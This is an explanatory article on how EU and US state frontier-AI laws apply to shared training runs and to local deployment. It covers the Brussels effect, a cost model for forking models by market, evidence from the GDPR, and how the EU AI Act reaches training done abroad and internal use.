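# Which AI safety obligations bind the shared training run and which bind local deployment

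## How a frontier model is made, sold and regulated

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Few companies build them, because training one takes weeks or months on very large numbers of specialised chips. A company normally builds one model and sells it everywhere it does business, so people in Lyon and San Diego use the same one. That model therefore falls under several sets of laws at once. The European Union and California each have their own rules, and New York and Illinois have since passed theirs.

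Some of these rules cover what all customers share, such as the model's training data. Others cover how the developer offers the model in one country. A company can add an age check to its French website without changing its American one, but removing a French novel from the model for French users alone is harder.

### From raw data to paying users

The developer first collects text, computer code and images, much of it from the public web, and adds licensed archives, material that it pays people to write, and text that other models produced. Engineers then remove duplicates, spam and other material that they or the developer's lawyers want to exclude. The remaining data forms one training set for all markets. A developer could prepare a second set for a country with stricter copyright rules, but it would have to train a second model to use it.

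Pretraining, the first and largest stage of the training run, uses this data to produce a model, which consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, describes weights as parameters that scale the signals passing between the neurons of a neural network. They start out random. The training program feeds in a passage, has the model predict the next fragment of text, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Each document shifts a great many weights slightly, so no single weight holds a particular document. Nobody has a reliable way to remove a document's contribution without training again from scratch, and every market gets whatever pretraining put into the model.

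A pretrained model only continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, a series of smaller stages, makes it answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some of them. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly, and set it problems whose solutions a computer can check. All of this changes the weights again, and by default every market gets the same model. But a national version costs much less to make at this stage than earlier, because the developer can copy the pretrained weights and post-train the copy differently. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls a split nearer the start "early forking" and notes that it may leave a company maintaining two sets of technology.

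Before release, and often during training, the developer tests the model. Staff and outside experts try to get its help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and measure how far it gets. These tests measure what the weights can do, so the findings hold in every jurisdiction where the same weights are used. The government that receives the results, the form they take and the date they are due can vary by jurisdiction, as can tests of local additions, such as a filter for requests in Italian.

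The finished weights are computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers keep copies in several data centres, sometimes on different continents so that replies arrive quickly. They can choose the countries, but a thief who copies the files from the worst-guarded site gets the same model that all the other sites hold. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, a practice called open weights, and after that they have little practical control over where or how the model runs.

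The last stage is deployment, which means making the trained model available to users. When a customer types a request, the developer's servers add standing instructions, screen the text, pass it to the model and screen the reply before sending it back. The developer also handles accounts, prices, age checks, usage logs and labels on AI-generated content. Nearly all of this can vary by country if the developer knows where the customer is, and so can the launch date. Bertuzzi says in the Euronews explainer *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that some of the most advanced models might reach Europeans a few weeks later than other users while companies finish their compliance work. Varying deployment by country is more complicated when customers are businesses, as many are, because they build products on the model and choose which countries to sell them in.

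### What a law can attach to

The training run, the weights and the service are distinct. The training run is a computation that takes place in particular data centres over particular weeks and then stops. It produces the weights, which last as long as anyone keeps a copy. The service is what customers pay for, and it exists only while somebody runs the weights for them.

A single statute can apply to more than one of these. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, covers any company that has "trained or initiated the training" of one (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Starting to train a model therefore brings a company under the law, possibly before the model has a single user. Some of the duties arise only later. Before making a new frontier model available to third parties, for example, the developer must post a report (Mayer Brown, 2025). Even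 without a release, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

Security rules mostly concern the weights. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, an EU code and companies' voluntary commitments, and found measures to protect the weights in eight of them. Some duties fit none of the three objects. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, which binds the company as an employer, largely regardless of the model it is building.

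Legislators can also change what a law regulates. Bertuzzi recalls that the EU's AI Act at first covered applications of AI, and that lawmakers extended it to the underlying models only after ChatGPT launched in 2022. The extension added duties about how developers make models to a law about products in use.

### The Brussels effect

A rule on something that all markets share may affect customers the legislature never had in mind. *The Brussels Effect* (2012), by the Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford, is the best-known account of how this happens. It starts from the "California effect" described by the political scientist David Vogel. Manufacturers had to meet California's strict consumer and environmental rules to sell in its large market, and they found it economical to apply those rules to everything they made, so one state set the standard for the rest.

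Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argues that a jurisdiction can do this to the whole world only under five conditions:

1. Its market is large enough that foreign firms would rather adapt than leave. The exposure of the particular industry matters here. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while EU car rules did take hold among Korean and Japanese makers, which had a strong presence there.
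2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the expertise to write and enforce rules and the power to shut out firms that disobey.
3. It prefers strict rules. A firm that meets the strictest standard will often meet the laxer ones as well, so the strictest is the one that spreads.
4. It regulates inelastic targets, which cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave for another financial centre.
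5. The firm's product or conduct is non-divisible: keeping different standards for different markets is illegal, technically impossible or not worth the money.

The first four conditions only let a jurisdiction make foreign firms follow its rules in its own market. Whether the firms also follow those rules elsewhere depends on the fifth, which is that the requirement is indivisible, meaning that a firm cannot meet it in one market alone. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, credits this condition with "the most analytical work in the theory". Her clearest case is a merger. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which the American authorities had already cleared. This ended the deal everywhere, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Film distributors, by contrast, could treat markets separately,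 using region codes to sell different versions of DVDs in different parts of the world. How costs determine whether a requirement is divisible is a separate subject.

The third condition has a consequence when several governments regulate at once. If one is stricter on one point and another on a different point, Bradford notes, a firm that cannot split its product may have to satisfy both. It will then follow a stricter standard than either government wrote.

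The fourth is ambiguous for AI because writers use "inelastic" in two senses. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, uses it to describe demand, meaning whether customers keep buying once regulation has changed the product, and Siegmann and Anderljung do much the same. Bradford uses it to describe mobility, and in that sense a training run looks fairly elastic, since a developer can rent chips in another country, while the European users of the finished model stay where they are. That is a good reason for a legislature to tie duties about training to the sale of the model, as the AI Act does, rather than to the place where the computation happens.

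Bradford distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies follow one jurisdiction's rule elsewhere even though no law there requires it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rule into their own law. Governments sometimes do this because companies that already follow the rule lobby for it, so that their domestic competitors bear the same cost.

Phone chargers illustrate both the de facto and the de jure effect. The EU required phones sold there to charge through a USB-C port from 28 December 2024, as Android Authority's *Say goodbye to charger chaos* (2024) reported. Apple had its own connector and had said it did not like regulators making hardware decisions, but it made USB-C its company-wide standard more than a year before the deadline, according to Fortune (2023), so new iPhones sold in America also had the port the EU required. This de facto effect did not extend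 to everything Apple sold, since the company stopped selling the older iPhone 14 and iPhone SE in the EU rather than redesign them. Saudi Arabia then made USB-C compulsory from 1 January 2025, as its regulator CST announced (2025). This looks like a de jure effect, and Gizmodo's *Saudi Arabia Passes Law Requiring USB-C Charging on New iPhones* called the law similar to the EU's. However, CST's stated reasons were convenience, lower costs and less electronic waste, so the evidence that Saudi Arabia copied the EU is the laws' resemblance and timing.

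### The laws in play

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers must be open about how they built their models, account for copyrighted material in the training data and give enough information to businesses that build on the models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, must also identify and reduce risks to society at large. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can comply. Most leading Western developers have signed it, though Bertuzzi names Meta as an exception.

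Three American states have laws on frontier developers, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports as what the laws have in common. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state has already opened a portal where developers must register by that date, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 follows in 2027 and, unlike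 the other two laws, requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The federal government has acted mostly through executive measures, which have not all moved in the same direction. An order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and one of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. But on 12 June, CSIS reports, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Access returned on 1 July. In Congress, the debate is mostly about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A House draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). *Senate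 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models.

These regimes overlap a good deal. All nine that CSIS compared require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. They differ in which models and dangers they cover, and the EU covers more of both than any state does. Where the duties coincide, the same work may satisfy every government. Other duties differ. Illinois requires an audit, for example, and the EU requires an account of the training data. A developer with a single model has to decide how widely to apply each of these requirements, and which it can meet in one place without changing what it does elsewhere.

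## When it pays to build one model for every market

A developer can follow almany rule in one country and ignore it elsewhere if it is willing to pay for a second version of its product. A requirement is indivisible when following it in one market alone costs more than following it everywhere, and divisible when it costs less. The same rule can therefore be indivisible for one company and divisible for another, and a company that sells one version everywhere today may find it cheaper to build separate versions next year.

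Bradford identifies three obstacles to separation, which are legal, technical and economic. The merger of General Electric and Honeywell illustrates the legal obstacle. Car emissions are the usual example of the economic one. In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Frankenreiter quotes Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, who wrote that General Motors builds to California's standard for the whole United States. Privacy was often the example of the technical obstacle. According to another passage that Frankenreiter quotes, Google could not easily isolate the data it collected in the EU and so had to run its worldwide operations by EU rules.

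For software, technical barriers to separating markets are mostly economic. A company can almost always separate its markets if it is prepared to build its system twice, so people who say it cannot are usually talking about the cost. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore restate Bradford's condition as the difference between the cost of selling one compliant version everywhere and the cost of selling different versions in different places.

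### Early and late forks

Much of that difference depends on the fork, the point in production where the versions separate. A fork is early if it comes before or during pretraining and late if it comes afterwards. The company has to repeat more work when the fork comes earlier.

How early a developer has to fork a system depends on the rule. The developer may have to train a new system on new data if a law requires it to cope reliably with situations unlike those it was trained on, but can comply with a law requiring a chatbot to tell people that it is a chatbot by adding a line of text to the screen. Siegmann and Anderljung give Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, as an example of a late fork. To comply with a 2018 revision of the rules on such systems, Tesla cut back Autopilot's functions in the EU through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

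Rules with the same aim can require changes at different stages of development. If a law against discrimination by hiring software sets a standard for the software's decisions, a developer may be able to comply by adjusting a finished model. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act also set standards for the training data of high-risk systems, and a developer whose data fell short might have had to retrain. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted that, for similar reasons, platforms such as LinkedIn would keep a single job-recommendation algorithm worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung agree when a rule requires changes to the underlying model, but they point out that a company can add human oversight or a filter in the EU alone.

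After the fork, the company pays a duplication cost to make and maintain the second version. Much of this cost is lost economies of scale. Serving one more customer with a trained model costs little compared with training it, so a developer does best by spreading one training run over as many customers as it can. Having two versions also divides the engineers' time and the usage data from which the company learns what to improve.

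A company that sells two versions must also pay to identify which customers must get which one. It can check a user's internet address or ask where the user lives. Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be cheap, and mostly a fixed cost, as long as regulators accept a good-faith effort. The cost rises if the penalty for mistaking a European for an American is severe, because the company will then pay for more accurate checks.

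A company deciding whether to build one model for every market must also weigh the cost of extending compliance to customers whom the law does not protect. For some duties this cost is close to nothing. Once a company has written a risk-management procedure for Europe, following it elsewhere may take a few more staff. For other duties the cost grows with the number of users. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 estimate that Facebook employed between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and as long as people do that work, twice as many users need nearly twice as many moderators. The cost of having a person oversee an AI system's decisions, where a rule requires it, could grow in the same way.

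Compliance can also make the product worse, or less attractive to customers who never asked for it, and the lost sales count as a cost too. Occasionally compliance increases sales instead, because some customers prefer a product that meets a strict standard. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand, for example, treat the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality. A company may also fear being accused of double standards if it meets the standard only where required. Campaigners have criticised Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries than in rich ones, and Siegmann and Anderljung think AI companies are unusually exposed to such criticism from the press and their own employees.

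### The developer's choice

Six quantities capture most of this. All of them cover the same period, such as the commercial life of one model.

- *R* is revenue from the regulating market, after the ordinary costs of serving customers there.
- *F* is the fixed cost of compliance, which the company pays once however many customers it has.
- *v* is the additional cost of complying for customers in the regulating market.
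- *w* is the cost of complying for customers everywhere else, including sales lost because the product is worse.
- *D* is the duplication cost.
- *I* is the identification cost.

The payoffs here are relative to the profit the company would make in the rest of the world with an unmodified model. If it sells one compliant version everywhere, it earns *R* − *F* − *v* − *w*. If it sells a compliant version in the regulating market and the original elsewhere, it earns *R* − *F* − *v* − *D* − *I*. If it leaves the regulating market, it earns −*I*, because it still has to recognise users there to turn them away.

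*F* and *v* appear in both of the first two expressions and cancel out. One version therefore beats two when

*w* < *D* + *I*.

This is the definition of indivisibility in symbols. The cost of complying in the regulating market, however large or small, does not affect whether a company extends the rule to other markets.

That spending does affect whether the company stays. One global version beats leaving when *R* + *I* > *F* + *v* + *w*. Two versions beat leaving when *R* > *F* + *v* + *D*. *I* drops out of the second condition because the company pays it whether it builds two versions or leaves.

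Four invented cases show how the conditions interact. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and in every case *F* = 20, *v* = 10 and *I* = 5.

| Case | *R* | *D* | *w* | One version | Two versions | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 3,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 2,930 | 1,965 | −5 | One version |
| (b) | 3,000 | 2 | 40 | 2,930 | 2,963 | −5 | Two versions |
| (c) | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,470 | 1,965 | −5 | Two versions |
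| (d) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | −530 | −35 | −5 | Leave |

People who predict that a rule on training will spread usually have case (a) in mind. A second version would need its own billion-dollar training run, while complying elsewhere costs only $40 million, so the company sells the compliant model everywhere. In case (b), extending compliance costs the same, but the company can meet the rule with a late fork that costs $2 million, so it sells separate versions. Splitting gains it only $33 million on revenue of $3 billion, so a company that valued simplicity might still sell one model.

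In (c) the fork is as early and as expensive as in (a), but the company makes it anyway. Perhaps the rule removes an ability that customers elsewhere pay a lot for. Spending $1,005 million on a second model and on telling users apart is then cheaper than giving up $1,500 million. A company will build a second model if a rule is unwelcome enough, so expensive retraining does not by itself make the rule global. The outcome depends on *w* as well as *D*.

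Case (d) differs from (c) only in the size of the regulating market. The company would lose $530 million with one version and $35 million with two, so it pays $5 million to block users in that market instead. It would build two versions and stay if revenue there exceeded $1,030 million. In practice, a company can also leave a market partially or temporarily, for example by delaying a launch.

*D* stays about the same whether a developer has a million customers abroad or a billion, but *w* tends to rise with sales. If a rule costs a company 1% of its revenue outside the regulating market, *w* is 40 when that revenue is $4 billion and 1,500 when it is $150 billion. All else equal, a developer whose business is mostly elsewhere is therefore the most likely to build a separate version, so Siegmann and Anderljung expect a larger outside market to weaken the Brussels effect.

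The value of *w* depends partly on what competitors do. A slightly worse product loses few sales if every rival's product gets worse in the same way. This is one reason Siegmann and Anderljung expect more global compliance in industries with few firms. They cite the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other large platforms applied worldwide.

The model also assumes that a product legal in the strict jurisdiction is legal everywhere. If one country requires what another forbids, the company has to build separate versions or leave one of the markets. Some laws come close to requiring separate versions. China, India and Indonesia require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. The draft AI Act said that high-risk systems should take account of the geographical setting in which people would use them. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that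 a very strict reading, under which systems for Europe had to learn only from European data, would have worked against any Brussels effect.

A company that has already split its product for another reason has paid part of *D*, so it costs less to apply the next local rule only in the market that requires it. Siegmann and Anderljung make this point about companies that already sell a separate product in China.

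The table leaves out a fourth option, which Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold call evasion in *AI regulation*. The company moves the regulated activity to a more permissive country and keeps supplying the original market from there. In their example, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and showed snippets to readers in Europe, where the scanning might have infringed copyright. When evasion works, the company keeps *R* and avoids nearly all the other costs. It works only against laws that depend on where the activity happens, and Lancieri and colleagues think it is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond by extending their laws abroad.

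### What a second model costs

For an early fork, *D* is roughly the cost of another pretraining run plus everything the developer builds on top of it. Siegmann and Anderljung put the training cost of GPT-3, released in 2020, at about $4.6 million. They also report that the computation used for leading models had been doubling about every six months since around 2010. Six more years at that pace would multiply it by about 4,000. Chips have become cheaper per unit of computation, so spending will have grown by less than that, but a frontier run in 2026 still costs far more than GPT-3 did. The $1,000 million in the table is a round figure, not an estimate for any particular model.

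*D* is also larger than the computing bill. A second pretraining run occupies chips and engineers that the company could have used for its next model, and one group of customers has to wait for that run to finish.

A late fork avoids most of this, because the developer starts from a copy of weights it already has. Post-training can use a lot of computing power when the model practises very large numbers of problems, but a national version does not need to repeat all of it. It can branch off near the end, with a short extra stage that teaches the copy to refuse certain requests or answer in a certain way.

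By the inequality, the company in case (a), where *w* is 40 and *I* is 5, splits as soon as *D* falls below $35 million. So a company may split over one rule that changes the weights but not over another. Confining a rule about pretraining data to one market requires a second pretraining run, while confining a rule about how the model answers requires an additional stage of post-training, which for many developers will cost less than imposing the rule on everyone.

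*D* includes more than the extra stage. Further training can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, including the model's refusals, so a careful developer will test the second version again before releasing it. The cost also recurs with each new model, so a company that replaces its model every three months pays for the fork four times a year. Between releases, it has two sets of faults to investigate.

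Developers can also split the models later in training. Suppose one country forbids training on a certain class of books. The developer could pretrain one model on material that is lawful everywhere, set a copy aside for the strict country, and continue training another copy on the forbidden books. This adds only the last stretch of training, rather than a second full pretraining run. The result might be worse than mixing the books in from the start, and the method doesn't help with a model already trained on them. Still, *D* for a rule on data depends partly on planning, and a developer that knows about the rule before the training run will face a lower *D* than one that learns of it afterward.

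### How divisible privacy rules proved

The best evidence on what companies do comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and gives people rights over it, such as the right to have it erased. It binds American websites when they serve people in the EU, but not when they serve Americans. If privacy protection were indivisible, Americans should have received it too.

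Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere in response to the GDPR, and commentators took this as proof of a Brussels effect. Frankenreiter checked whether other companies had done the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites at roughly weekly intervals from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were from the US or elsewhere outside the EU, and the rest were aimed at users in Germany and Britain. Between April and July 2018, when the law took effect, the non-European policies shown to Americans grew by 16.7% on average, while the European ones grew by 59.6%.

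A longer policy may still give Americans nothing, because a website can add new rights and reserve them for Europeans, as Pinterest did. So Frankenreiter also used a sample of policies coded by hand, scoring each on nine of the GDPR's requirements, once for American users and once for Europeans. Of the 150 American sites in this sample, 58 gave Europeans better terms in October 2018. Ten sites met more than half of the nine requirements for American users, while 52 did so for Europeans. The average score was 1.23 out of nine for Americans and 2.98 for Europeans.

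The low second figure means that many American sites had not adopted the GDPR's terms for anybody. Some of the missing Brussels effect is therefore non-compliance, or a belief that the law did not apply, rather than evidence of cheap forks. The 58 sites that wrote separate terms do provide such evidence, as does Amazon, which changed the policies on its European sites three days before the law took effect and left the American one alone.

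Siegmann and Anderljung had judged the GDPR more influential, citing a 2019 Princeton thesis which found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the rights to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. The two findings are compatible, since a site can offer both rights and still fail most of Frankenreiter's nine tests. His measure better shows whether companies extended the full set of rights, which most did not.

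Frankenreiter then asked why some sites had treated everyone alike. Among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, those with more visitors were more likely to offer the same terms to all. This counts against the idea that high separation costs drove uniform policies, although the sample is small. A large site can spread the fixed cost of separating users over more visitors, so if that cost were the reason, small sites should have been the most likely to treat everyone alike. The share of visitors from the EU made no significant difference. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to extend the protections, presumably because their customers care about discretion. In the model, *w* for these companies was small or even negative. Frankenreiter also suggests that the biggest platforms may have hoped to persuade American regulators that no new law was necessary.

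A company can also abandon uniformity that rests on *w*. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their personal information, but by January 2019 its policy offered full deletion only in "certain jurisdictions".

Frankenreiter acknowledges that privacy policies are especially likely to show divisibility, because a company can limit a legal right to Europeans by adding a sentence. Changes to how a website works could be harder to confine to one market, and early evidence suggests that they spread beyond the EU. Peukert and Bechtold (2020), with colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and counted their connections to outside technology providers, such as advertising and analytics firms. The connections fell after the GDPR took effect, even on sites that catered to audiences outside the EU and that the law did not bind. Lefrere, Warberg and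 colleagues (2022), in *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers*, found that third-party cookies, which let outside firms follow a visitor from site to site, initially dropped on American as well as European news and media sites.

Bilge, Vervier and Santos, in *Can I Opt Out Yet?*, examined 2,000 popular websites and concluded that American sites behaved much like European ones. This is weaker evidence of spillover than it sounds, because the study compares sites by where they are based, and an American site's duties under the GDPR depend on where its visitor is.

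Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, tested whether websites track visitors differently depending on their location. Identical servers in ten countries visited the same list of globally popular sites, staying on each for 60 seconds without clicking the cookie banners that ask for consent to tracking. Among the 420 sites that loaded in all ten countries, visits from Germany and Spain produced an average of 4.8 connections to trackers per site, compared with 9.7 for visits from the other eight countries. Visits from Los Angeles, the American location, averaged 11.7, more than twice the figure for Germany and Spain.

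Yu and colleagues found that 119 of the 420 sites, or 28%, showed a banner in every country and 97 showed none anywhere. Most of the others showed one in only two or three countries. They read this as a moderate Brussels effect, but for tracking they prefer the phrase "Brussels shield", because EU law protects people in the EU and does much less for anyone else. Their snapshot cannot prove that the law caused the whole gap, since advertisers may have commercial reasons to treat countries differently. Enforcement also seems to matter. Brazil and South Korea require consent before tracking too, but their regulators have done less to enforce it, and visitors there encountered more trackers than visitors in Germany or Spain.

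Differences in the depth of the fork would reconcile these findings. A website that removes an advertising firm's code from its pages changes them for all visitors, and restoring the code for Americans takes deliberate work. A site that uses a late fork checks each visitor's internet address and holds the code back from Europeans until they consent. Many sites may have removed the code in the months around May 2018 because that was quick. By the time Yu and colleagues took their measurements, large sites had had years to build the late fork.

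The privacy record is good evidence about late forks in AI. Companies that could separate users cheaply often did, even though commentators had expected separation to cost too much, and the same should hold for age checks, labels and filters on a chatbot. But no website operator had to spend anything close to the price of a frontier training run to give Americans and Europeans different privacy terms, so experience with the GDPR doesn't show how companies would handle early forks, where *D* is that large.

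## How a law on sales reaches training done abroad

A company that trains its model in Texas can still be required to report to the EU on how it did the training. The AI Act does this through a market hook, a legal rule that applies to a foreign developer because its product is on sale or in use in the jurisdiction. Keeping the training run abroad, as Google did with its book scanning, does not help a developer avoid a law that depends on where it sells.

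### From the sale back to the training run

Article 2(1)(a), which Pistillo quotes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A provider is anyone who develops or commissions a model and markets it under their own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. A free chatbot also counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include downloads, phone apps, and copies on a customer's own machines. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market.

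Article 2(8), by contrast, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that comes before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers are still using for research or prototyping before release, and the European Commission's FAQ, *Scope and objectives*, repeats the exemption. Read alone, these passages suggest that EU law applies only once a model is released.

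The duties on providers also cover earlier stages of a model's development. The Act's preamble says that providers of models with systemic risk should assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's "lifecycle", which the European Commission treats as starting with the large pretraining run. Smaller experimental runs before that are not included. Later development by the provider, or by a contractor it pays, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

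Suppose an American developer pretrains a model of this class from January to April, finishes post-training in June, releases the model at home in July and launches it in France in September. By the September launch, it needs technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and it has to publish a summary of the training content. Under the guidelines, its copyright policy and risk assessment should also have covered the model since January. A risk assessment begun in September would be too late to inform decisions about whether to continue the pretraining run, and the developer cannot document tests whose results it threw away. If it plans to sell in Europe, it therefore has to do this work while it develops the model, even though the Act does not apply during those months on a literal reading of Article 2(8).

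If the developer cancels the French launch in August, and nobody else brings the model to Europe, the hook has nothing to catch. The training run and its dangers are the same as before, but the developer owes the EU no documentation, no summary and no risk assessment. (It may still owe something for using the model in-house, which is a harder question.)

Two readings reconcile the exemption with the lifecycle. The duties may bind nobody until the sale, then apply to everything since January. Or a model intended for the European market may be regulated from the first day of pretraining. The Commission seems to hold this stricter view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act partly supports this view, because a provider that expects its model to cross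 the compute threshold for systemic risk may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. That duty would make little sense if the Act had no force until the sale. The difference between the two readings matters most when something goes wrong in training and the developer then shelves the model, because if the duties depend on a sale, the developer has broken none of them.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that disagrees has to risk a fine and argue its case in court. The Commission has promised to update the guidelines as technology and markets change. In May 2026, its page *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) mentioned no revision, and the September statement to Soares used the same starting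 point as the 2025 guidelines.

### Two versions from one pretraining run

A developer that wants to apply a rule only in the EU will usually prefer to fork the model late, pretraining once, copying the weights, and post-training one copy for the EU and another for everyone else. The two copies then have different weights and may behave quite differently, so it is unclear whether the law should treat them as one model.

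On a plain reading of the European Commission's guidelines, the version sold in Europe and the version sold elsewhere are the same model. Later development by the provider never creates a new model, even if the provider hires another firm to make the European version, because work done on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk would then apply throughout the model's development and use, including to a version not sold in Europe.

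This would change the developer's calculation, because it would pay for the fork and still owe the risk duties on both versions. The developer would need a second pretraining run to take the non-European version outside the Act. The obstacle to splitting would be legal, as it was when the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell.

A developer would have good arguments against going that far. The guidelines cover successive stages of development and techniques such as distillation (training one model to imitate another), but not parallel versions for different markets. Article 2(1)(a) still requires a supply in the EU, and a court might hold that a version sold only in Japan does not meet that condition. The Act also defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, so the dangers of the Japanese version would matter only as far as they could reach Europe. Some could,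 since a model that helps someone in Japan break into computer networks can also help them break into networks in Europe.

The duties that concern pretraining apply more clearly. Both versions come out of the same run, so the developer has to account for that run as soon as it sells either of them in the EU, and forking the model afterwards does not remove that duty.

An independent company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. In 2025 it acknowledged that few modifications might reach that level. For those that do, the new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification, not the original training run.

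### A model that arrives without its developer

A developer may sell its model only outside the EU, but a customer, such as a Korean software firm, may then build the model into a translation app and sell the app in Spain. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model counts as being on the EU market as soon as the app is, and the developer still counts as the model's provider.

The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model there, including in products meant for the European market. Not advertising in Europe isn't enough. If the developer does exclude the EU, the Korean firm becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

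The duties may fall on a company that cannot perform them. The Korean firm would have to document a training run it never saw and summarise data it does not hold. If the model carries systemic risk, the firm would also have to assess and reduce that risk, even though it may only be able to query the model over the internet. Unless the developer helps, an honest firm will probably leave the model out of its Spanish app. The Commission's stated aim is that every general-purpose model in use in the EU should comply with the Act, but the rule only ensures that somebody is answerable for each model, whether or not they can comply.

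Open weights make the exclusion harder to interpret. A developer can publish its weights under a licence that forbids use in the EU, but the guidelines set no test for how hard it must try to enforce the ban. The Act exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties, but only if the licence lets people use and pass on the model freely. A licence with that ban would seem to fail this condition, so a company that brought the model into the EU anyway could not claim the exemption.

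### A model that never leaves the company

Developers also use models that they have not released. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, expects companies to rely increasingly on unreleased models to help build their successors. California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, but the AI Act does not mention it by name. Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal use an open question and argues that the Act covers most of it.

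The argument depends on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, meaning a working product with a model inside it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, sets out four routes by which internal use could bring a company under the Act:

- The Act covers a company that puts a system into service, and its definition of that phrase includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union".
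- Placing a system on the market could include supplying it for the developer's own business in the EU.
- The Act covers those who use a system in the course of their work and are located in the EU, which could include a foreign developer's European staff.
- It also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use what their system produces, for example when engineers in Munich receive code from a model running in Oregon.

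Each of these routes requires some connection with Europe. Even on this broad reading, the law does not reach a company whose staff and computers are all in California if nobody in the EU uses the output of its unreleased model.

Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting *systems* into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing them on the market. A developer could therefore object that running a model in-house does not trigger the law. Apollo Research answers that staff nearly always use a model through some system, with tools and permissions attached, and that under the preamble, a provider's model counts as being on the market once the provider puts its own system containing it into service. This answer is reasonable, although it relies heavily on the preamble, which guides the interpretation of EU laws but cannot create duties by itself.

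A developer could also invoke Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems that exist for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research reads this narrowly, borrowing a distinction from the EU's chemicals law between small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions and research aimed at a product. On this reading, the exclusion would cover a model built with deliberate flaws for researchers to study, but not one that writes training code for next year's commercial release. The analogy with chemistry is loose, however, and Apollo Research accepts that the Commission might interpret scientific research more broadly, to include AI research on the scale of CERN's particle collider.

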